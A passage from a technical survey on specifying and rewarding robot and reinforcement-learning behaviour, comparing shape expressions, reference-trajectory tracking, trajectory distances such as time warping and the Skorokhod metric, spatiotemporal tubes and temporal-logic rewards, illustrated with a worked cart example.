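| 12 to 14 | slope −0.67 | 0.49 |
| 15 to 17 | level at 7 | 0.13 |
| 18 to 20 | slope 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 21 to 25 | level at 9 | 0.10 |

The worst segment decides the result. Its error is 0.49, so the pulse passes at a tolerance of 0.5 and fails at 0.1. Strictly, it fails at 0.1 only with these parameter values, since other values or other cutting points might fit better. (The paper gives the two sloping lines offsets of 17 and −5. Those fit the data if time runs from the start of the whole recording, whereas the formal definition restarts it in each segment.)

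The tolerance is in squared units, so it is easy to misjudge. An error of 0.49 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.7, about a third of this pulse's 2-unit depth.

The language also allows a unitless measure, 1 − R², which is the share of a segment's variation that the curve does not explain. This measure works poorly for level segments, because the best level line through noisy data explains none of the variation, so 1 − R² is 1 however small the noise. An expression with level segments, such as the pulse, therefore needs the mean squared error.

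### The four runs of the cart

"One smooth out-and-back move" can become an optional flat stretch, a rise, a hold at a level of at least 3, a fall and another flat stretch:

(lin(0, b₁) ∪ ε) · lin(a₂, b₂) : a₂ > 0 · lin(0, h) : h ≥ 3 · lin(a₄, b₄) : a₄ < 0 · lin(0, b₅)

The symbol ε stands for an empty segment. Let every other segment last at least two samples, and let the tolerance be zero. Three of the runs then divide as follows:

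| Run | Flat | Rise | Hold | Fall | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0, 1, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | none | 0, 1, 2 | 2.9, 2.9 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A and B match. D has the right form and fails only because h would have to be 2.9, which is too low. C does not match because it has no hold, meaning two equal samples in a row at 3 or above. A slower double trip with a hold each time would also fail, because the second trip doesn't fit into the final flat stretch.

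The expression also matches runs it should reject. It doesn't fix the level of the last segment, so a cart that goes out to 3.5, drops back to 3.4 and stays there would match, unless we add |b₅| ≤ 1. The expression also accepts the run 0, 0.1, 4, 4, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, in which the cart leaps from 0.1 to 4 in one step. This run matches because the first two samples form the rise, the next two form the hold, and the language doesn't require neighbouring segments to join up. We can add a requirement that each segment start within 1.5 of where the previous line would have continued. A and B meet this requirement, but the run with the leap doesn't, because its hold starts 3.8 away.

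Deadlines are constraints on durations. For example, reaching the hold by time 6 means that the flat stretch and the rise together last at most 6 samples. If a path skips the flat stretch, the duration of that stretch is undefined and any constraint on it fails, so the expression needs separate alternatives for paths with and without the flat stretch.

A positive tolerance loosens the limits. At ν = 0.01, run D matches, because a level line at 3 misses its two samples by 0.1 and 0.1² is 0.01. Run C would need a tolerance of about 3.2. Requiring h to be at least 3 + √ν ensures that the cart reaches 3. Conditions such as a₄ < 0 weaken even more, because a line with slope −0.0001 fits a level stretch almost perfectly. A useful slope constraint therefore needs a minimum steepness.

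### Shape automata and the search for matches

To match an expression, a program first translates it into a shape automaton, which is a network of locations joined by edges. Each edge is labelled with one segment type and its constraint. The pulse becomes a chain of six locations and five edges, a union becomes two branches, and a repetition becomes a loop. The automaton also stores the parameter values already fixed, so that the program can check that the second b has the same value as the first.

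A path through the automaton cuts the signal into pieces, one for each edge. The error of a path is the largest fitting error along it, and the error of the signal is the smallest error among its paths. *Specifying and detecting temporal patterns with shape expressions* (Ničković, Qin and colleagues, 2021) proves that expressions and automata describe the same noisy languages.

To find a pattern inside a long recording, the method adds an edge at each end that accepts any data before or after the match without penalty. The search is difficult because the recording can be cut in so many ways. If an expression has k nested concatenations, a match has k + 1 segments and k + 2 cutting points, counting its start and end. Each point can lie almost anywhere among the n samples, so the number of paths grows at least as fast as n^(k+2). The pulse has four concatenations, so it has six cutting points,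 and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to place them in a recording of 1,000 samples.

That figure is the number of paths, but a program does not have to visit each one separately. If no segments share parameters, it can record the locations reachable at each sample, which takes roughly n² fits per edge. Shared parameters complicate this because the program must also track their values. Ničković and colleagues prove that the work becomes proportional to n if the length of a match is limited.

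For the general case they use a greedy method:

1. Start at the first sample and at the beginning of the automaton.
2. Fit the next edge's curve to a minimum number of samples, subject to its constraint. If the error exceeds the tolerance, this edge fails.
3. Otherwise add samples one at a time. Keep the parameters as they are and update only the error, which is cheap.
4. When the error exceeds the tolerance, fit the curve again. If the new fit is good enough, continue adding samples. If not, the segment ends at the last sample that worked.
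5. Repeat from there with the following edge. Where the automaton branches, try every branch and keep the longest complete match.
6. After a complete match, record it and begin again behind it. After a failure, begin again one sample later.

The greedy method makes each segment as long as possible and never goes back to try a shorter one. Suppose the cart's positions are 0, 0, 0, 1, 3.5, 3.5, 2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0. The run matches the cart's expression if the first flat stretch takes two zeros and the rise takes "0, 1". But the method gives all three zeros to the flat stretch, so the rise has to use "1, 3.5". This leaves a single 3.5 for the hold, and the attempt fails. When the method starts again later, it finds a match from the third sample onwards. That is good enough for searching a recording, but when used to test the whole run, the method wrongly rejects it.

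### Heartbeats and an aircraft elevator

The first of two case studies by Ničković and colleagues concerned right bundle branch block, a heart condition in which electrical impulses don't reach the right ventricle by their normal route. It gives the heartbeat a characteristic form on an electrocardiogram. They described this form with seven segments: two exponentials, a rising line, a falling line, another rising line and two more exponentials. They constrained only the signs of some parameters. They then searched a ten-second recording (10,000 samples) from a 70-year-old patient, in which a human expert had marked four such pulses, and measured error as 1 − R².

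| Tolerance | Matches, loose expression | Matches, one slope above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.24 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The loose expression gives the right number only at tolerances of 0.02 and 0.10. Requiring the first rising line to have a slope above 0.5 gives the right number even at 0.70, where a curve needs to explain only 30 percent of the variation. This single piece of medical knowledge made the tolerance much easier to choose. But the experiment used one recording of one patient and doesn't show how often the expression would match a healthy heartbeat.

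In a scaling test, the search took 0.46 seconds for 1,000 samples and 10.12 seconds for 10,000. Ničković and colleagues call this almost linear, although ten times as much data took 22 times as long.

The other study used a simulated aircraft elevator, the control surface that tilts the nose up or down. When the pilot's command jumps to a new value, the elevator overshoots and oscillates before it settles, which engineers call ringing. The shape expression was a line with a slope above 0.5 followed by a decaying wave, a + b·sin(ct + d)/(ct + d). Matching the expression to the signal finds the ringing and also gives its parameters. For jumps of size 1, 2 and 3, the slope of the rising edge was 1.36, 2.83 and 4.75.

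The paper also states that the amplitude and frequency of the ringing fell as the steps grew, but this is true only of the signed values. Frequency depends on the size of c, and the fitted values of c were −2.05, −3.31 and −5.21, so larger steps gave faster ringing. The amplitude, which is the size of b, fell from 3.03 to 2.83 and then rose to 8.76. Fitted parameters need some care when interpreted physically.

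In the 2021 version, a second expression required a step in the pilot's command and then ringing in the elevator's position. It matched both a normal response and a faulty one because no constraint linked the size of the step to the level at which the elevator settled.

### Generating signals from an expression

A shape expression can also generate example trajectories, which help its author see what it allows and can serve as inputs for testing another system. Basset, Dang and colleagues (2021) generate these examples in two stages in *Sampling of Shape Expressions*.

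The first stage chooses the sequence of segments. Their example is a train of pulses in which each pulse has four or five segments, and the train ends with one more level segment. The sampler gives a sequence of m segments a probability proportional to zᵐ, so all sequences of the same length are equally likely, and z controls the average length. For z close to 0, the sampler nearly always returns the shortest train, which has five segments, while z ≈ 0.786 gives an average of 15 segments.

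The second stage chooses the parameters. The pulse train has 11 that can vary. The method starts from any permitted combination, picks a random direction, moves to a random permitted point along that line, and repeats. After enough steps, every permitted combination is about equally likely. However, the requirement that segments join up is an equation, so the permitted points form an infinitely thin sheet, and a random line almost never meets it at a second point. Basset and colleagues therefore accept small mismatches, which turns the sheet into a thin layer. Moving through a thin layer is slow, but changing one parameter at a time helped in practice.

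They used the pulse train to test the elevator model. An STL formula required that, after a steep change in the pilot's command, the elevator get to within 0.1 of the command in at most 300 time units and stay that close for 50. The tester looked for a pilot command that would make the formula's score negative, meaning that the elevator had violated the requirement.

| Pilot commands allowed | Search method | Result |
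|---|---|---|
| any values from 0 to 8 at five points | particle swarm | violation after 20 simulations and 94 seconds |
| pulse trains only | particle swarm, discarding invalid commands | none after 102 simulations and 353 seconds |
| pulse trains only | the sampler | violation after 10 rounds and 32 seconds |

Both searches found a failure, but the unrestricted search used a command that no pilot would give, while the sampler used a plausible one. Each row appears to report a single search, so the times are only a rough guide. The experiment sensibly uses a shape expression to describe realistic inputs and an STL formula to specify acceptable outputs.

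### Learning an expression from examples

Bartocci and colleagues' tool ShapeIt does the reverse, inferring an expression from recordings. It approximates each recording with as few line segments as the tolerance allows and groups segments with similar slopes, offsets and durations. Each group becomes a letter, with a range for every parameter, and each recording becomes a word. A standard algorithm then learns an automaton from the words, and the tool converts the automaton into an expression.

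ShapeIt learned the sequence B · D · A · C · D · A · B from 57 light spectra of one type of wine, with a tolerance of 0.05. Each D · A pair, a rise followed by a fall, captures one of the two main peaks. The expression misses a small third peak, which would need a lower tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.5, the expression is reduced to K · (L ∪ M), a first segment followed by one of two others. The whole process took 29 seconds, nearly all of it for the segmentation.

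Somebody could apply ShapeIt to recordings of good runs and use the learned expression to judge a policy. But ShapeIt learns only from examples of acceptable behaviour, so the expression, like a reference trajectory, can include accidental details of those runs.

### Related languages

Several other languages also describe the course of a trajectory and not just its limits. Timed regular expressions use conditions in place of curves, and each condition must hold throughout its part of the signal. They also have an "and", and a bracket that limits how long a part may last. For the cart, one could write

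⟨x < 3⟩[0,6] · (x ≥ 3) · (x < 3)

which allows exactly one stay above 3, beginning by time 6. This short expression accepts A and B and rejects C and D. It would also accept a cart that leaps to 4 and back, since it contains no slopes. Ničković and colleagues note that such matching is sensitive to noise. One faulty reading of 2.99 in the middle of the stay would split it in two.

An extension of STL lets a formula freeze a value, which means storing the signal's value at one moment and comparing later values with it. A formula can then require the cart to hold its position to within 0.1 for two steps, wherever that position is. With ordinary STL predicates on position alone, the formula has to specify the position in advance.

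*Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) builds formulas from whole paths, each with a mean position and a permitted spread at every moment. Formulas join paths with "or", "followed by" and "until", the last of which allows a switch from one path to the next at any time. Evaluating a formula gives a distance from ideal behaviour, where 0 is the best value. In the main version, the distance at each moment is the number of standard deviations from the mean, and the overall distance is either the maximum or the integral of these values over time.

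In their example, the mean height is t/3 for three time units, while the standard deviation shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4. A robot that stays at height −1 is 2 standard deviations from the mean at the start and 8 at the end. The maximum distance is 8, and the average is about 4.3.

Run A can serve as the mean path for the cart, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the formula can be "rest at 0 until run A's movement". A and B then both have a distance of 0, because B only differs by resting for two steps longer. C has a maximum distance of 14. D has 2.4, since its plateau is 0.6 too low. A cart that held at 4.1 would meet every requirement of the instruction but would also get 2.4, because the distance measures how typical a run is, not whether it meets a limit.

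Grover and colleagues see the logic as a way to express preferences. It has no "not", "and" or "always". For hard safety rules, they suggest adding an STL formula and setting the distance to infinity when a run violates it. If we add F[0,6](x ≥ 3), D's distance becomes infinite, while the run at 4.1 keeps its distance of 2.4.

These formulas are easy to learn from demonstrations. The algorithm groups trajectories that begin similarly, computes their mean and spread, follows them until they depart from the learned path, and repeats the process from there. It recovered sensible paths in five small examples, including one in which an agent avoids an obstacle, visits a coffee machine and then goes to a goal. Grover and colleagues argue that people will find such formulas easier to understand than STL, but they did not test this with people or train a policy.

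**Learned judgements.** Some forms are easy to recognise but hard to describe. *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis* (Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of voltage regulators, whose output should settle after a disturbance. An expert can see whether the remaining ripple is harmless but struggles to write down the criteria. In the paper's language, SIGMA-SPEC, a timed regular expression finds the relevant stretch of signal, and further operations trim it and measure features such as slope and dominant frequency. A machine-learning model trained only on normal examples then rates how unusual those features are.

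One such model, using four features, correctly classified 87 percent of stretches from the regulator it was trained on. A version with fixed thresholds on three simple measurements found only 14 of 48 faults, but the comparison is rough because that version used different test data and a cruder way to locate the stretch. The model's accuracy fell to 77 percent on a similar 3.3-volt regulator, 44 percent on a 1.5-volt one, and 45 percent in a detailed transistor-level simulation. In that simulation, 58 of the 64 stretches were normal, so labelling every stretch normal would have been 91 percent accurate. A specification with a learned part therefore needs fresh validation whenever the system changes, and presumably also when a policy's behaviour shifts during training.

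### What a reward built from fitting error would have to solve

A search of arXiv in late 2026 found no paper that trains or tests a reinforcement learning policy against a shape expression. The closest work is Basset and colleagues' elevator test, where the system was a conventional controller and the expression described its inputs. An obvious first approach would be to reward a run with ν minus its cost, but it has several problems. This reward is positive when the run matches the expression with some margin and negative when it does not match.

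The reward would arrive late. Until a run ends, it may be unclear whether a level stretch is the hold or just a pause in the rise, so the error is not settled at each step. Brozovich and colleagues describe the same difficulty for formal specifications in general. The error also depends only on the worst segment. For the noisy pulse, improving the rising edge would not increase the reward until the falling edge's error had dropped from 0.49 to below 0.35. The minimum in STL causes the same shadowing.

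Squaring and averaging the errors would leave some deviations almost unpenalized. A cart that stops at 2.9 instead of 3 has a mean squared error of only 0.01, so a learner gains little by moving the last tenth. In a hold of 100 samples, a jump of one full unit at a single sample also adds just 0.01. Limits that matter for safety would have to be specified as separate requirements, for example in STL.

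Speed is also a practical concern. Scoring a trajectory of 1,000 samples takes 0.46 seconds, so scoring a million training runs of that length one after another would take more than five days. The 0.46 seconds was measured with a prototype on a laptop, and faster code would surely help. Using the greedy method as a reward can also make the reward jump when the movement barely changes, because a tiny change in one sample can move the end of a segment and turn a match into a failure. An exact search over all cuts would avoid most of these jumps but require much more computation.

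Finally, the policy would need memory to track how far it has got. In experiments in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), policies given only the current state did poorly on tasks that required memory, while policies also given the state of a task monitor did well. The policy could likewise receive the current location of a shape automaton. For a pattern like the pulse, the automaton would also have to supply the signal's starting level, because the policy must later return to it.

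## Matching a reference trajectory, exactly or with tolerance

Engineers routinely train policies to copy recorded movements, especially for humanoid robots. The recording usually shows a person walking, dancing or handling objects. Engineers convert it to fit the robot's limbs and use the result as the reference trajectory.

### Turning distance into a reward

The most common distance is the mean squared error. Shape expressions also use it, but exact trajectory matching uses it to compare the policy's trajectory with the reference at each moment, so a correct movement at the wrong time counts as an error.

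For training, designers usually turn the error e at each step into a reward:

r = exp(−e²/σ²)

The designer chooses σ, and the reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 when the error equals σ, and 0.02 when the error is twice σ. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy example motions, and most later work on humanoid robots builds on its method.

A robot's reward has many terms because the robot has many body parts. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong et al., 2025) measures errors in position, orientation, speed and rate of rotation. It averages the square of each error over a chosen set of body parts, applies the exponential to each average, and adds the four results. Three penalties discourage joints near their limits, jerky commands and collisions between the robot's own parts. A training run ends early if the torso's height or tilt, or the height of a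 hand or foot, strays too far from the recording. *HuMiT* (2026) also weights the terms, with 2 for the positions of body parts and 1 for the position of the pelvis, so the designer still has to choose how to trade them off.

Even these policies don't copy everything in the reference. Pushes and differences between the simulator and the real robot make the robot drift from the recorded path. Liao and colleagues therefore keep the recorded heights but shift the reference horizontally to the robot's position and turn it to face the same way as the robot. The robot can then keep the style of the movement without having to return to the recorded path.

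### Results on humanoid robots

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained a single policy on 700 hours of recorded human motion, using 128 GPUs for a week. In simulation, the policy completed 99.6 percent of recordings of kinds of movement absent from the training data. The robot's body parts were on average 24 millimetres from their reference positions, measured relative to the pelvis. On a real robot, the policy completed 123 of 124 recordings with an average error of 26 millimetres, although the error at the feet was 54 millimetres.

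Luo and colleagues chose tracking because it provides feedback at every frame and uses the same reward for walking, dancing and crawling. With a formula, by contrast, the score may depend on something that happens only at the end of a run. Tracking also captures style, so their robot can walk as if drunk, injured or happy. It would be very hard to write predicates for "happy".

A tracker's apparent accuracy depends on what one compares. In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a policy on a real robot with four recordings of 13.5 to 32 seconds. One version follows the reference relative to its own body and has no information about its position in the room. The other also receives its position from motion-capture cameras.

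| Version | Body error relative to pelvis | Distance from the correct place at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Without position | 29 mm | 1.15 m |
| With position | 27 mm | 0.06 m |

The two versions score almost equally well on the first measure, but the robot without position data finished more than a metre from where it should have been. A human operator steering the robot can correct that error, but a robot putting a bottle on a table by itself cannot.

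A low average error can also hide falls, because the average includes only the frames before a fall. On a benchmark of 2,500 recordings, an experimental policy by Cao and colleagues had a joint error of 0.058 radians and completed 84.9 percent of the recordings. Their main policy had a larger error, 0.075 radians, but completed 90.3 percent. The contrast was greatest for jumps, kicks and other fast movements. The experimental policy again had the smaller error but completed only 55.6 percent of these, compared with 84.7 percent for the main policy.

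Joint error is a useful but imperfect guide to the quality of a motion, because some faults barely change the pose. A foot that slides along the floor may be only slightly out of place in every frame, yet people notice it at once. In *HumanTracker*, a benchmark by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), six robotics researchers compared pairs of robot motions that followed the same reference. They preferred the motion with the smaller joint error in about 80 percent of cases. A model trained on such comparisons matched their preferences in 91 percent.

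Researchers who use reference trajectories often also write explicit conditions for success or failure. Luo and colleagues count a run as failed if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot differs from the reference by more than 25 centimetres. A run avoids failure if each of these heights satisfies the STL formula G(|h − ĥ| ≤ 0.25), where h is the height in metres and ĥ is its reference value. *HIGenNTO* (2026) reports tracking error and task success separately. Success depends on the robot's final height and uprightness when climbing stairs, and on the box's final position when moving a box. These criteria come from the reference motions but leave out most of their detail.

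A reference may contain a failure. *Track-and-Complete* (2026) starts from a video of a person failing at a task, so copying all of it would teach the robot to fail too. The policy therefore tracks the video only up to a cutoff. A vision-language model estimates this cutoff because the trajectory doesn't mark where the useful part ends.

### Run A as the reference

The cart example shows the strengths and weaknesses of exact matching. The reference is run A, the movement the speaker had in mind. The table compares the results of exact matching with those of the STL formula φ and the shape expression.

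| Run | Wanted verdict | STL score of φ | STL score with speed limit | Shape expression | Mean squared error from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | match | 0 |
| B | accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | match | 2.42 |
| C | reject | 0.5 | −1.5 | no match | 2.08 |
| D | reject | −0.1 | −0.1 | no match | 0.06 |

Exact matching ranks D, which never gets past 3, far ahead of B and C. It also ranks C, which makes three violent trips, above B, which makes the right movement two steps late. No error threshold can fix this, because any threshold loose enough to accept B also accepts C and D.

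B does even worse under the exponential reward. With σ = 1, the rewards over the 12 steps add up to 12 for A, 11.4 for D, 7.9 for C and 5.4 for B. A cart that never moves gets 7.2, because it differs from A during only six steps, while B differs during eight, and large errors all give a reward near zero. A learner that can't yet keep up with the reference may therefore do better by standing still than by making the movement late. Ending a run early when the error becomes too large, as Liao and colleagues do, would reduce this incentive.

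D's failure is consistent with the margin property because D lies just outside the guaranteed band around A. Requiring a trajectory to stay less than 0.5 from A at every step would be safe, but it would reject B.

As with fuzzy paths, distance also doesn't measure the direction of a deviation. The cart that holds at 4.1 instead of 3.5 is exactly as far from A as D is, but it scores 0.9 on φ, which is better than A's score.

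### Matching with some freedom in time

Dynamic time warping is one of several distances that allow for late or uneven timing. It compares two sequences after stretching parts of them. It pairs their samples in order, first with first and last with last, and leaves none out. One sample may be paired with several others. The distance is the smallest total difference between paired samples over all such pairings.

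A program finds it by filling in a table. Let c(i, j) be the difference between sample i of one sequence and sample j of the other, and let W(i, j) be the smallest total for the sequences up to those samples. Then

W(i, j) = c(i, j) + min( W(i−1, j), W(i, j−1), W(i−1, j−1) )

where W(0, 0) = 0 and all other entries with a zero index are infinite. The last entry is the distance. For A and B it is 0, because A's first zero can pair with all three of B's opening zeros, and the rest then lines up.

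Without a limit on stretching, a run could be very late and still match. If B started two steps later, its distance from A would still be 0, but it would pass 3 at time 7 and miss the deadline. The usual safeguard is a band, which allows two samples to pair only if their times differ by at most w steps. With w = 3, B still matches perfectly but the later run does not. The band also reduces computation, because the program fills in only part of the table.

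Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, use time warping while a robot is moving. If something holds the robot back, a target that follows the clock runs ahead, and the controller may take shortcuts to catch up. Their method compares the robot's recent path with stretches of the planned path, searching only forwards from the previous target, and picks the target at the end of the best-matching stretch. A reward built this way would need to encourage progress, since a cart that waits at 0 forever matches the start of A perfectly.

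A simpler relaxation sets two tolerances, τ for time and ε for value. Two trajectories are (τ, ε)-close if, for every moment in either one, the other has a value within ε at some moment no more than τ away. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) proposed this in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* to check whether a finished system behaves like the model engineers built it from. They explain that testing against the written specification alone is not enough because much of a complex system's behaviour is never specified, so a system can satisfy every requirement and still do something undesirable that its model does not do. The same argument supports checking a policy against a reference.

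For a given τ, the smallest suitable ε is the largest difference, over all moments, between one signal's value and the closest value of the other within the time window. Abbas and colleagues print this formula with the minimum and maximum swapped. They also write closeness as a temporal-logic formula, by adding copies of each signal shifted in time and requiring at least one copy to be close enough at every moment. Matching with tolerance can therefore be part of a larger formula if the reference is available as a second signal.

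Both definitions compare single runs, but a policy may behave differently on each run. Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati extend closeness to random systems in *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems*. They compare the distribution of values at each moment, again allowing some shift in time.

Closeness has a weakness of its own, which is that it ignores the order of events. Several peaks in C can all match A's only peak, even though C returns to 0 in between. The Skorokhod metric prevents this. It uses a retiming, a continuous function r that stretches and compresses the time axis but always moves forwards. The distance between x and y is the smallest value, over all retimings, of

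max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| )

The first part measures how far the retiming moves any event, and the second measures the remaining difference in value. Time and position have different units, so someone must decide how much lateness is as bad as one unit of position error.

| Distance from A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Smallest ε when τ = 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
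| Skorokhod, one step counts as 1 | 1.2 | 1.75 | 0.6 |
| Skorokhod, one step counts as 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.6 |

The Skorokhod values are computed with straight lines connecting the samples. C's distance is 1.75 because C goes from 3.5 to 0 and back to 3.5, while A rises and falls only once. Under any retiming, one of C's two peaks or the dip between them must line up with a value of A that is at least 1.75 away.

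All of these distances correctly rank C last. They rank B first, except when the Skorokhod metric weights a one-step delay the same as a position error of 1. A tolerance of ε = 0.5 with τ = 2 classifies all four runs correctly, but it works because ε equals A's margin above 3, which we can calculate only if we know the requirement. This tolerance would also reject the harmless run in which the cart holds at 4.1.

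### What closeness guarantees about a formula

The margin property covers runs that stay close to each other at every moment. A transference theorem extends the idea to runs that are close in the Skorokhod metric. If x satisfies a formula and the distance between x and y is less than δ, then y satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. The theorem changes the formula in two ways:

- each inequality loosens by the largest amount that its function can change when the signal's values change by δ
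- each time window [a, b] grows to [a − 2δ, b + 2δ]

The window grows by 2δ at each end because it bounds the time between two events, and each event can shift by δ. The operators stay the same, so if x goes to one place and then another, y also comes near both places in that order, perhaps a little later than planned.

For the cart, let one step count as 1. D is 0.6 from A, so the theorem applies for any δ slightly above 0.6. Since A satisfies F[0,6](x ≥ 3), D must satisfy roughly F[0,7.2](x ≥ 2.4), but the theorem does not guarantee that D reaches 3. A's actual peak gives a sharper bound. A satisfies F[0,6](x ≥ 3.5), so D must reach about 2.9, which matches its actual peak.

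The same distance is small enough to guarantee the upper limit. A never exceeds 3.5, so D can't exceed about 4.1, which is well below 5. How closely a policy must track the reference therefore depends on how much margin the reference leaves for each requirement. A designer who relies on tracking should choose a reference with ample margin. If the cart's reference held at 4 instead of 3.5, a tracking error of 0.6 would be harmless.

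### From a formula to a tube

The methods so far start with a reference and use the formula to check it. Jagabathula and colleagues instead start with the formula and compute spatiotemporal tubes, which are regions for the policy to follow.

A tube assigns a region Γ(t) of the state space to every time t. It is valid for a formula if every trajectory that stays in Γ(t) at all times has a positive robustness score. A policy's trajectory satisfies the formula if it stays inside a valid tube. This result, called the satisfaction lemma, follows immediately from the definition, so the hard part is constructing the tube, for which Jagabathula and colleagues use earlier methods.

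For example, a tube centred on run A and extending 0.4 to each side is valid because, by the margin property, every run inside it scores at least 0.1 on φ.

For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

k ( r(t) − ‖x(t) − c(t)‖ )

where k is a positive constant and the double bars denote distance. The reward is positive inside the tube and negative outside, and it is highest at the centre. For a box-shaped tube, the reward adds up the distance to the nearer wall in each dimension, again with a minus sign outside. The policy receives the time as an extra part of the state, because the same position can be right at one moment and wrong at another. It doesn't need its past, since the tube already fixes what should happen when.

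Jagabathula and colleagues tried the method on three simulated systems:

| System | Length of task | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-wheeled robot | 35 s | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart with a swinging pole | 20 s | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft | 15 s | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

The two-wheeled robot had to stay in one area from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid two obstacles. The cart had to swing its pole upright within 5 seconds and keep it within 15 degrees of vertical. The cart also had to be between positions 4 and 5 from 10 to 12 seconds, and between −4 and −3 from 18 to 20 seconds. For the spacecraft, an existing formula-based controller can compute each command in about a microsecond without any training, but its commands exceeded the force the thrusters could produce. The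 learned policy's commands stayed within that limit by design.

The trained cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds, when its position mattered most, and then recovered. Jagabathula and colleagues count the recovery as an advantage, because some tube-based controllers break down completely once the system leaves the tube. They also acknowledge that a short excursion could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting and that their method gives no hard guarantee. After an excursion the lemma no longer applies, so one has to check directly whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. They plot trajectories for each task but give no satisfaction rates, so it is unclear how often the policies succeed from other starting points.

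### What the tube gives up

No valid tube for φ can contain both A and B. At some time up to 6, the whole of a valid tube must lie at 3 or above, since otherwise a run inside it could take a position below 3 at every step and never reach the goal. A is above 3 only at times 3 and 4, and B only at times 5 and 6, so at least one of them would be outside the tube at that time. The designer, or the program that builds the tube, must therefore decide in advance when the cart should arrive, a choice the formula leaves open.

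The spacecraft's formula leaves a similar choice, because it allows either of two intermediate targets. The designer of a box-shaped tube has to choose one of them before training starts. If the other turns out to be easier to reach with the available thrust, the policy can't switch to it without losing reward. A tube fixed in advance also suits scheduled tasks better than responses to events. It can't express "stop within 3 seconds after a pedestrian appears" unless the designer knows when the pedestrian will appear.

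The reward narrows the choice further. In a run of fixed length, the policy cannot change the radius r(t), so the radii add the same amount to every policy's return. The best policy is therefore the one with the smallest total distance from the centre, however wide the tube is. The same is true in each dimension of a box, where the distance to the nearer wall equals half the width minus the distance from the middle. In effect, the method turns the formula into a reference trajectory and trains the policy to match it exactly. If the reward were zero inside the tube and negative outside, the policy could use the tube's full width, but the reward would not favour keeping a safe distance from the edge.

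A run can leave the tube and still have a positive total reward. With the tube around A and k = 1, the rewards add up to 4.8 for A, 3.6 for D, −5.2 for C and −9.2 for B. D leaves the tube at times 3 and 4 and violates φ, but its other ten steps earn enough to keep the total positive. In a box-shaped tube, a good value in one dimension can also offset a violation in another. Anyone using this reward should therefore test the finished policy against the original formula.

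Even so, the tube helps with training because it gives feedback at every step, whereas the formula's own score may depend on a single moment. Its centre line is also derived from the requirement rather than from a human recording, so a trajectory that stays close enough to it is known to satisfy the requirement.

### When to use each kind of statement

A reference is the best choice when the exact details of the movement matter, as in dancing, or when people recognise good movement but cannot describe it. It also suits an attacker who wants a policy to imitate a chosen target policy. Tracking a reference is the only one of these methods with results on hundreds of hours of varied motion. It is a poor choice when many different trajectories would be acceptable or when a small difference can determine whether the policy succeeds.

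Temporal logic formulas suit limits, deadlines and conditions that trigger a response. They can distinguish a value of 2.9 from 3 and accept any arrival time up to a deadline of 6, but whoever writes them has to know the thresholds and anticipate the unwanted behaviour. Shape expressions suit movements with a known sequence of phases and flexible timing, such as a pulse or an out-and-back trip. They are currently more practical for examining finished runs than for training.

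A designer can also combine a distance limit with a formula. For the cart, the designer could require a time-warping distance of at most 2 from A and a positive score on φ. The distance limit excludes C, and the formula excludes D. A and B pass both tests, as does the cart that holds at 4.1.

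## Turning a formula into a reward

A robustness score describes a whole run, but most reinforcement learning algorithms take a reward after every action. The simplest fix is to give the score as a single reward when the run ends. Designers can also score a sliding window of the run, use the formula to constrain another reward, or split the formula into subgoals with fixed times. If the simulator is differentiable, they can follow the gradient of the score instead of using a reward.

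### Paying the score once, at the end

If every reward is 0 except the last, which is the score ρ(φ, 0), the undiscounted return equals the score. Maximising the expected return then maximises the expected score.

Li and colleagues used this scheme in 2016. They believed they were the first to apply temporal logic to reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. They wrote their requirements in a new language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), because STL requires a time interval on every temporal operator. A robot that puts a beer in the fridge must open the door, place the bottle and close the door in that order, but its designer may not know how long each step should take. If an interval is too short for the robot's motors, no policy can satisfy the formula. TLTL keeps STL's inequalities and its minimum and maximum rules, makes the intervals optional, and applies to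 runs of any finite length. It also has a "then" operator. The formula "φ then ψ" is satisfied if ψ holds at some time and φ holds at least once before then.

Their learning algorithm runs the current policy several times and gives each trajectory a weight proportional to e^(R/η), where R is its score. It then moves the policy towards the trajectories with the largest weights, and η keeps each move small. The algorithm compares whole trajectories, so it can work with a single score for each trajectory.

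Li and colleagues first tested this on a simulated arm with three joints. In one task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles:

F G(distance to goal < 0.2) and G(outside both obstacles)

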